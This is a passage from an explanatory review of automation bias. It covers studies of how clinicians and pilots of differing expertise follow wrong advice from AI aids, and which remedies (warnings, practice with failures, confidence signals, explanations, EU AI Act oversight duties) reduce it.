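Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. In one comparison on a simulated flight task, pilots caught more of the automation's failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. Reading instruments is part of a pilot's job, so the pilots might have caught more malfunctions even without automation. Their higher score is therefore better evidence of skill than of automation affecting them less. Training also did not stop the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message.

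### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

Breast screening allows a better test, because biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. A reader examines the mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be abnormal and leaves the interpretation to the reader.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, in which the software had made an unusual number of mistakes. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked ten correctly, marked the wrong place in 11 and left nine unmarked. Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers for further tests that the researchers then recruited 19 other professionals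 to judge the same cases without the marks.

| Cancers recalled | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| The 9 that the aid left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 5 of those 9, without the probably undetectable ones | 33% | 54% |

Even the unaided readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, so these were hard cases. Six senior readers later re-examined all the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers judged from their ratings that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Excluding those six narrows the gap for unmarked cancers from 25 percentage points to 21, so the difficulty of the cases explains little of it.

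The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But any difference in qualifications should have favoured the aided group, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, the most highly qualified kind of reader, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. The aided readers recalled slightly fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them may have become more reluctant to recall anyone.

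Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching when they saw no mark, and that others noticed something ambiguous but took the missing mark to mean it was harmless. In the second case, the readers were using the software to diagnose, although its designers built it only to direct attention.

A more recent experiment avoided the problem of comparing different people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations both with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is close to the earlier one.

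### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Neither of these studies reports whether the more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

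| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, a mistake that leads to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

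These figures do not measure how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a hospital. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It is unclear which way the error rate distorts the result. Frequent mistakes give readers more chances to become suspicious, so they might be more likely to follow wrong advice from a system that rarely errs.

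The radiologists also made all their ratings with advice on the screen, so there is no unaided baseline. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the other 28, and the very experienced radiologists may have done better on those 12 simply because they are better at reading mammograms.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed ear infections from 21 images. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 18 images and wrong advice on three. Before seeing any advice, participants at every level of experience were already less accurate on those three images than on the other 18, and the advice widened the gap.

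### Specialists and less experienced doctors with newer AI

Language models such as ChatGPT can suggest diagnoses for rare diseases that most doctors have hardly ever seen, so the gap between specialists and other doctors should be wide. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels, from doctors who had just finished their residency to consultant haematologists (specialists in blood diseases). Each diagnosed five real cases from admission records, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning as well.

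Before they saw the list, the haematologists did significantly better than the other doctors. Afterwards the groups no longer differed significantly, because only the less experienced doctors had improved. With seven doctors in each group, the study can't show that the differences disappeared completely. The model's reasoning added no significant benefit beyond the list.

The study by Yu and colleagues is weaker evidence about wrong advice than its conclusions suggest. They report that when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 46, 95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). But they counted an answer as improved only if the doctor reached the correct diagnosis, and a list without that diagnosis could hardly help anyone do so. The odds ratio therefore does not separate doctors whom the list misled from those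 it failed to help. It also combines all four levels of experience, so it does not show whether specialists were better at resisting wrong advice. The doctors rated the bad lists as less useful, but only after learning the correct diagnosis.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a larger experiment, how much advice and experience each changed the odds of a correct decision. In the experiment, 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture), first alone and then with advice from an image-recognition system.

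| Factor | Odds of a correct decision multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice | 10.0 |
| High accuracy without AI | 2.44 |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 |
| Relevant formal qualifications | 1.40 |

A person with all three human advantages would have odds about 6.5 times as high (2.44 × 1.89 × 1.40), which is still a smaller effect than that of correct advice. Participants' trust in AI had no significant effect once the other factors were included.

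Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The figure is actually an odds ratio, so someone who is right half the time without correct advice would be right about 91% of the time with it. Experienced staff were more accurate overall, but this doesn't establish how well experience protects people from wrong advice. Protection would mean that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by less than it lowered the accuracy of less experienced staff.

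Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kücking's group in which non-specialists and junior staff agreed with wrong advice more often. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* suggests that staff with little training or experience in wound care may gain most from AI and also accept more of its mistakes. The two go together because people who readily follow the AI's advice benefit when it is right but also follow it when it is wrong.

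Specialists may gain more from a model when they can check its explanation against what they know. In a study described by LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, radiologists were most accurate when a language model's diagnosis came with a step-by-step explanation of which image features supported it and which ruled out other diagnoses. But explanations sometimes did more harm than good in an experiment with skin images, reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), that involved both primary care physicians and people with no medical training.

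### Experts who reject good advice

If experts defer less, they should also reject more advice that is right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often doctors rejected both right and wrong advice. Doctors diagnosed ear images, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The table covers the 499 judgments in which the AI disagreed with the doctor's first answer. The figures for junior residents' rejections are calculated from the study's totals.

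| | Accepted the AI's answer | Final diagnosis correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors deferred to the AI least, perhaps because expertise gave them confidence in their own judgment. But their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's answer. When doctors of any level accepted its answer, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time, so the professors would probably have done better to accept it more often. Experience did seem to help doctors choose when to disagree, since junior residents were wrong after about five in six of their rejections.

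Wrong advice did little harm in this study. Across all 1,300 judgments, doctors corrected 384 of their first answers after seeing the AI's, and they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a disagreement only 13 times. The AI was very accurate, so doctors had few chances to be misled, and these numbers would be different with a poor aid.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a study of doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake when the AI gave them the right answer. Some of the experts' reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two looks at the same images. They can't be automation bias, because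 the experts went against correct advice.

Skilled people can sometimes tell good advice from bad, but bad advice can still sway them. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, endoscopists judged lesions with and without an AI system's opinion. For every five lesions they judged correctly without it, they judged seven correctly with it. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means no influence, correct advice had an influence of 3.48 and wrong advice 1.85.

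### An aid that may harm the best readers most

The clearest sign that an aid can hurt experts more than others comes from a trial of the same mammography software that Alberdi's group studied. In that trial, 50 professionals judged 180 cases both with and without the aid, and the original researchers found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that gains for some readers were hiding losses for others. They scored each reader's skill without the aid as

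discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

A reader who recalls everyone scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. Six readers scored at least 0.65. The researchers divided the 60 cancers into 15 that at least half the readers had missed without the aid and 45 easier ones.

The aid raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of the harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) among the six best readers. Without the aid, those six caught 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. With it, they caught about 26%, so they lost their entire advantage.

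A plausible explanation is that missing marks may have reassured experts about cancers they would otherwise have found. The software correctly marked only about a quarter of the harder cancers, the cases where expertise makes a difference. Its misses made no difference to readers who would have missed those cancers anyway.

But the finding may be partly due to regression to the mean. The researchers chose the six best readers by their scores without the aid, and some of those readers probably made the group because of a few lucky decisions. Readers chosen this way tend to do worse the next time they are tested, with or without an aid. If the six were really no better than their colleagues at finding the harder cancers, luck alone would explain about 11 of the 14.5 points.

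Povyakalo and colleagues considered this unlikely because readers' overall skill scores did not correlate significantly with how many cancers they caught. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and the test did not separate the harder cancers from the rest. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. A fairer test would identify the best readers on one set of cases and measure the aid's effect on another. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that the aid harms the best readers, but this has not been established.

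### Experience with one particular aid

All 20 of the aided readers in Alberdi's study had used the software in the earlier trial, and that experience may have made them easier to mislead. In the trial's three sets of cases, the software left few cancers unmarked, and somewhere between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers. A reader who had learned to treat a missing mark as a sign that a case was cancer-free would therefore have been wrong more often in the new set.

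The researchers had disguised the change, and many readers did not notice it. Ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought that the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Readers could also miss a similar change without any deception if a hospital updates its software or begins to screen a different group of patients.

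Long use of an aid may also weaken the skill an expert needs to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to refer to this result when it mentions a decline of about 6% in unaided tumour detection. The fall is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate.

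A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or season. It also doesn't show whether the endoscopists had lost the ability to see adenomas or had got used to searching less carefully. Either would make them worse at noticing adenomas the AI had missed.

Experience with an aid's failures can have the opposite effect, as when students in the space-station task became more careful after one wrong diagnosis. Years of using an aid are therefore a poor guide to how safely someone uses it. A better guide is how often the aid has failed while they were using it and whether they learned of the failures.

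### Knowledge of AI in general

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of general knowledge in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice, which for some came from an AI system. The researchers compared participants' behaviour with their background in AI.

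Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more relied on it too readily. This tendency levelled off among those with the most background. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the researchers described the AI as highly tested.

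The experiment is unusually large, and it covers countries with very different AI industries. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who identify aircraft might behave differently. Horowitz and Kahn also couldn't assign people to know more or less about AI. People who know a lot about it may also differ in education, age or enthusiasm for technology, any of which could affect how they take advice. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a little instruction will make people more careful. In one trial, even doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

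### Why skilled people still accept wrong advice

Knowing that an answer is wrong requires both looking at the evidence and recognising what it means. In simple terms,

chance of catching an error = chance of looking properly × chance of recognising the error after looking

Skill at the task mainly improves a person's chance of recognising wrong advice when they check it. Suppose a novice pilot checks the aid's diagnosis against the gauges on 90% of flights but recognises a wrong diagnosis only half the time. The novice will catch 45% of the aid's errors. A veteran who recognises 90% of wrong diagnoses but now checks the gauges on only half of flights will also catch 45%. Years of trouble-free use could therefore cancel out a large difference in skill, although the veteran would still do better than the novice if both had to check the gauges.

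Experts also have to take in the evidence they look at. They read familiar displays quickly because they know what to expect, and an aid's answer can change what they expect. This may be why the airline pilots "remembered" signs of a fire that had not been there.

This weakness also extends to advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Doctors have good reason to take advice on hard cases, but those are also the cases where they are least able to tell that the advice is wrong.

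Expertise probably reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not remove it. The best evidence for a reduction comes from Dratsch's radiologists, but the missing baseline leaves its size uncertain. Expertise also seems to change the kinds of mistakes people make. Novices more often follow wrong advice because they can't recognize it. Experts often can, but they reject more good advice, and when the aid gives them no reason to search, they can still miss what they would have found without it. A hospital that relies on its senior radiologists to catch an aid's mistakes would therefore need to test them on cases the aid has missed, because neither their years of experience nor their accuracy without the aid shows how well they search when using it.

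## Why warnings to check fall short, and what works better

A hospital or an airline can warn its staff in an afternoon that an aid makes mistakes and that they should check it, which is much cheaper than changing the aid. Alberdi (2009) considered it too simplistic for designers to blame people's errors on complacency and see "proper training and indoctrination" as the natural defence. Even an experienced radar operator can miss a target that a computer fails to highlight, though they would have spotted it without the computer.

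In many experiments, participants followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong, so warnings don't eliminate these errors. How much warnings reduce them is less clear, because few experiments have compared strong warnings with weak ones or with no warning.

### Briefings, prompts and a second crew member

Skitka's report to NASA describes the most direct comparison, in which 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs did the flight task from the 1999 experiment. Each individual or pair had an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

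The researchers varied how strongly they urged the students to check. They told some students that they could compare the aid's directives with the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. The rest received the same order and a briefing on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

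| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus a briefing on automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

The briefing reduced commission errors, although students who received it still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. It did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either type of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same pattern.

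According to the NASA report, the briefing worked significantly better than either of the other instructions. The published averages and spreads clearly support only the comparison with students who were told that they could check. The averages for the briefing and the order to check were less clearly different. With about 32 individuals or pairs per group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 3.31 and 2.59 about 14% of the time. The order to check may therefore account for some of the improvement that the report credits to the briefing.

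The briefing may have helped with only one kind of error because a wrong directive appears on the screen at a particular moment, and a student who remembers the briefing can check the gauge before pressing the button. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the student has to keep scanning all the gauges while following a moving target with the joystick, and knowing about omission errors does not make that easier.

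Pairs did no better than individuals. Across all groups, people followed 54% of the wrong directives. If two people each had a 54% chance of missing an error and checked independently, both would miss it about 29% of the time, so a pair would follow fewer than two of the six wrong directives. The experiment was large enough to detect such a difference. The second student evidently did not act as an independent check, perhaps because both saw the same directive at the same time. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and they had to speak up before the pilot responded.

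Professional pilots working in pairs made the same errors in a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center. They also "remembered" signs of an engine fire that were not there, as individual pilots had done before. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second pilot helped.

### Practice with an aid that fails

In the space-station task, Manzey's group warned every participant and showed some of them the aid failing during training. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training and others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault, so they were probably no better prepared for a fault the aid missed.

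Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case with 23 engineering students. All learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The others practised with an aid that caught every fault. In the subsequent test, the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

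| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a drop from 80% to 18% is unlikely to be due to chance. The groups were almost equal at the second missed fault because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a real failure. Practice seems to work by letting people experience that first failure in training rather than on the job, where it may be dangerous.

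Practice with missed alarms did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. 74% of them followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. On the earlier faults, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49% of the readings they needed, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. Getting people to check diagnoses would therefore be valuable, but neither the warning nor the practice did so effectively.

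Reichenbach and colleagues gave their 88 students a similar warning, and those students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, compared with about 60% for Bahner's students. Something other than the warning must explain the difference. It may be that Reichenbach's students had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and repairing faults without the aid before they could take part, so all of them had shown they could check a diagnosis. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested whether such a qualifying requirement is the cause.

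Practice with failures has the best record of the training methods covered here. Seeing one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session also made Reichenbach's students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. But trainers would have to include every important kind of failure, and they may not know what these are for a new aid. The students were also tested on the same day they practised, so a pilot who practises once a year might have lost the benefit by the time an aid fails.

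### Doctors who had studied the limits of AI

The warnings in these experiments took minutes, and a longer course might work better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

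Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

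| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation.

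The trial shows that wrong advice can still do harm after training. The training may have reduced that harm, since untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI. The physicians who saw unaltered advice had correct recommendations for the same three cases, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

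### Why a general warning changes so little

A warning that an aid sometimes errs applies equally to every recommendation, although only a few are wrong. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, so it could not help a student decide which ones to check. An operator who takes such a warning seriously has to check all recommendations more often, which may do more harm than good.

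The table gives the average losses over 100 decisions for the earlier example, in which the aid is right 98% of the time. Each wrong decision loses 100 units. Each check loses 2.4 units and catches 80% of errors. In the last row, the aid marks ten of its answers as doubtful, and those ten include three-quarters of its errors.

| What the operator checks | Lost to checking | Lost to errors | Total |
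|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Half of the answers, chosen at random | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Every answer | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Only the ten doubtful answers | 24 | 80 | 104 |

A general warning moves the operator from checking nothing (the top row) towards checking everything (the third row). Errors fall, but the total loss rises, so an operator who soon goes back to not checking may be acting sensibly. A signal about individual answers halves the total loss. If a wrong decision caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, checking everything would lead to a much smaller total loss than checking nothing, and a warning that made people do it would be worthwhile.

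The warning also does not make checking any quicker. A pilot who has to compare four gauges during a climb needs the same few seconds after a briefing as before it. Moving the gauges next to the recommendation would shorten the check on every flight, whether or not the pilot remembers the briefing.

Experience with a reliable aid then contradicts the warning. If an aid is right 98% of the time, more than half of its users will see at least 30 correct answers in a row after the warning. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had not seen the aid fail came to trust it more during the session, despite being warned at the start. They had learned correctly that the aid was usually right, but this left them less prepared for the one wrong answer.

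Some people obey the warning and still make the error. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. An instruction to check can get people to open the readings without ensuring that they take in what they see. A supervisor who looks only at whether staff completed their checks would miss this problem. Supervisors could test for it better by occasionally asking operators what a reading was, or by inserting a wrong recommendation in a simulator to see whether operators notice.

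### Making people answer for accuracy

Operators who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check the automation, which a warning alone does not give them. In a 2000 experiment that Cummings cites, students made fewer errors when they had to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so it matters what employers hold people accountable for.

In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, however, making some airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

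That association is weak evidence that a sense of accountability prevents errors. The researchers looked for it only after seeing the main results, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Imposed accountability probably had no effect because airline pilots already answer to their employer for their decisions and share the danger with their passengers. An experimenter can add little to that, whereas students in a simulator start with no such responsibility.

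Accountability takes little effort to introduce, but it can backfire if following the machine is the easiest decision to defend, as it was for the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment tools they doubted. A hospital that investigates doctors only when they overrule an aid would teach them to agree with it. To encourage accuracy, the hospital would also have to review cases in which doctors accepted wrong advice.

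### Showing how sure the aid is of each answer

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, found that automation bias tends to increase when users get no feedback about the aid's confidence from one case to the next. McGuirl and Sarter's study of icing tested this with instructor pilots. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while a second also saw its confidence in its diagnosis change during the flight. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that was making things worse.

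A pilot can read a confidence level at a glance, so showing one suits urgent decisions better than most remedies do. It also directs attention to the cases where checking is most likely to help, as in the last row of the table above. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed that people use such information.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar display with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a green, yellow or red light for each recommendation. The score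 was an average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence from doctors that a remedy can work, because the comparison was randomised and both groups received the same wrong advice. But the interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter much. The gain also can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different models and compared different things.

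The physicians received the benchmark result and the case-by-case signal together, so the trial can't show which helped. The signal is the more likely cause, because a benchmark result is another general statement about the aid and has the same weakness as a warning.

The inserted errors may also have made the signal look better than it would be in a hospital. Three other language models have a good chance of detecting a wrong recommendation that researchers have substituted for a correct one. But ChatGPT's own mistakes may occur because the case is hard or the written record is misleading, and the other models may then make the same mistakes.

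Suppose each of three models fails to recognise one wrong diagnosis in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of wrong diagnoses (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same cases, all three will miss 20%. When all three miss an error, the wrong recommendation gets a green light, and the physician would be better off with no light, because it gives a false reason not to check. A fair test would use the aid's own errors rather than ones introduced by researchers, and would count how often each colour appeared beside them.

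People can also rely too much or too little on the display itself. If it often marks correct recommendations as doubtful, doctors will start to ignore it, as pilots do with an alarm that is usually false. If it rarely does, they may stop reading any recommendation with a green light. A hospital would have to check its accuracy regularly, especially after an update to any of the models behind it.

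### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the aid's answer can compare the two. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the recommendation rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation, but they kept most of their wrong answers when the recommendation was correct.

The results give a rough idea of what this protection costs. Suppose a clinician is right 60% of the time alone, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the clinician decides first and then, as in that experiment, accepts good advice on 15 of every 66 wrong answers and resists bad advice on 29 of every 31 right ones, the share of correct final answers is

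0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 15/66) + 0.1 × (0.6 × 29/31) ≈ 68%

That is better than the clinician's 60% but far below the 90% from always following the aid. With these numbers, deciding first beats always following the aid only if the aid is right less than about 65% of the time. The calculation overstates the disadvantage somewhat, because a quarter of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, and the clinicians might have changed their minds more readily for a better aid. Still, people who decide first are likely to defend some wrong answers.

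Deciding before seeing the aid's advice also takes as long as working without the aid, plus the time needed to consider the advice. A pathologist might accept the delay for the few slides that will determine a patient's treatment. A crew with ten seconds to classify a missile does not have that time, and an aid that withheld its warning until they had decided would defeat its purpose.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose milder forms of delay, which they call epistemic friction. One is a "reflection machine", which prompts people to think critically about a decision, for example by asking what evidence supports it. The other is a "defeater", information that gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. For the loan officer in their example, a defeater might be a note that the system's data contain few applicants with irregular incomes.

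A defeater is better than a general warning in that it can apply to the case at hand, but somebody has to know the aid's weak points in advance. A question that appears after every decision may become one more box to click, as the "Verify" prompt seems to have done. Defeaters and questions are both meant to make people think again, which takes time, so they suit loan applications and routine diagnoses better than emergencies such as engine fires.

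### Explaining the recommendation

If doctors could see how an aid reached its answer, they might notice where it went wrong. The Munich study of step-by-step explanations, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), is a good test of this idea because it also recorded how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

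In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | AI's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | Average length |
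|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% | 63 words |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% | 209 words |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 189 words |

When the table gives a range, the two figures are for cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong.

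Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures don't support this very well. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis as the AI about as often as those who saw almost none. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. That one case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points by which the step-by-step group outperformed the single-diagnosis group. In an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. In another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether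 the AI was right, the step-by-step group still did better. It is therefore uncertain whether the explanation itself made radiologists more accurate.

When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a ranked list gave that diagnosis more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. This result is more surprising, because a list of alternatives seemed to keep people thinking in the battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues. But the AI made more errors in the list format, and radiologists may have made some of the additional errors without its help. Nobody can tell how much of the 63% to 80% the list caused without knowing how often unaided radiologists gave the same wrong diagnoses.

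Explanations also take time to read. At about 240 words a minute, the average step-by-step explanation takes 47 seconds, compared with 16 for the single diagnosis. That may be acceptable for a difficult scan, but a pilot in a stall would not have time to read either, and would need a display that shows the evidence in a form that can be read as quickly as a gauge.

### Leaving out the recommendation

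A status display shows information without recommending an action, so it cannot give a wrong recommendation. The icing experiments gave this approach only tentative support, and the displayed information can still be wrong.

Without a recommendation, people have to work out more of the answer themselves, and some will do worse than the computer would have. In the study by Layton and colleagues, for example, some pilots burned extra fuel when they had no suggested route. Burning a little more fuel is worthwhile if it keeps a plane from flying between merging storms, but when an aid usually gives better answers than its users do, showing those answers could save more lives.

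Whether a system should recommend an answer or only organise the evidence depends on whether people can form a judgment in the time available. If they can, a display that organises the evidence keeps them involved and makes checking faster. If they can't, removing the recommendation leaves them with a problem they are unlikely to solve, and designers would do better to improve the aid, mark its doubtful answers and give people practice with its failures.

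### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, developers must provide a system in a way that enables users to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also enable users to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much.

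These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves aircraft largely to separate aviation rules, so its oversight duty will matter more to doctors than to pilots or missile crews.

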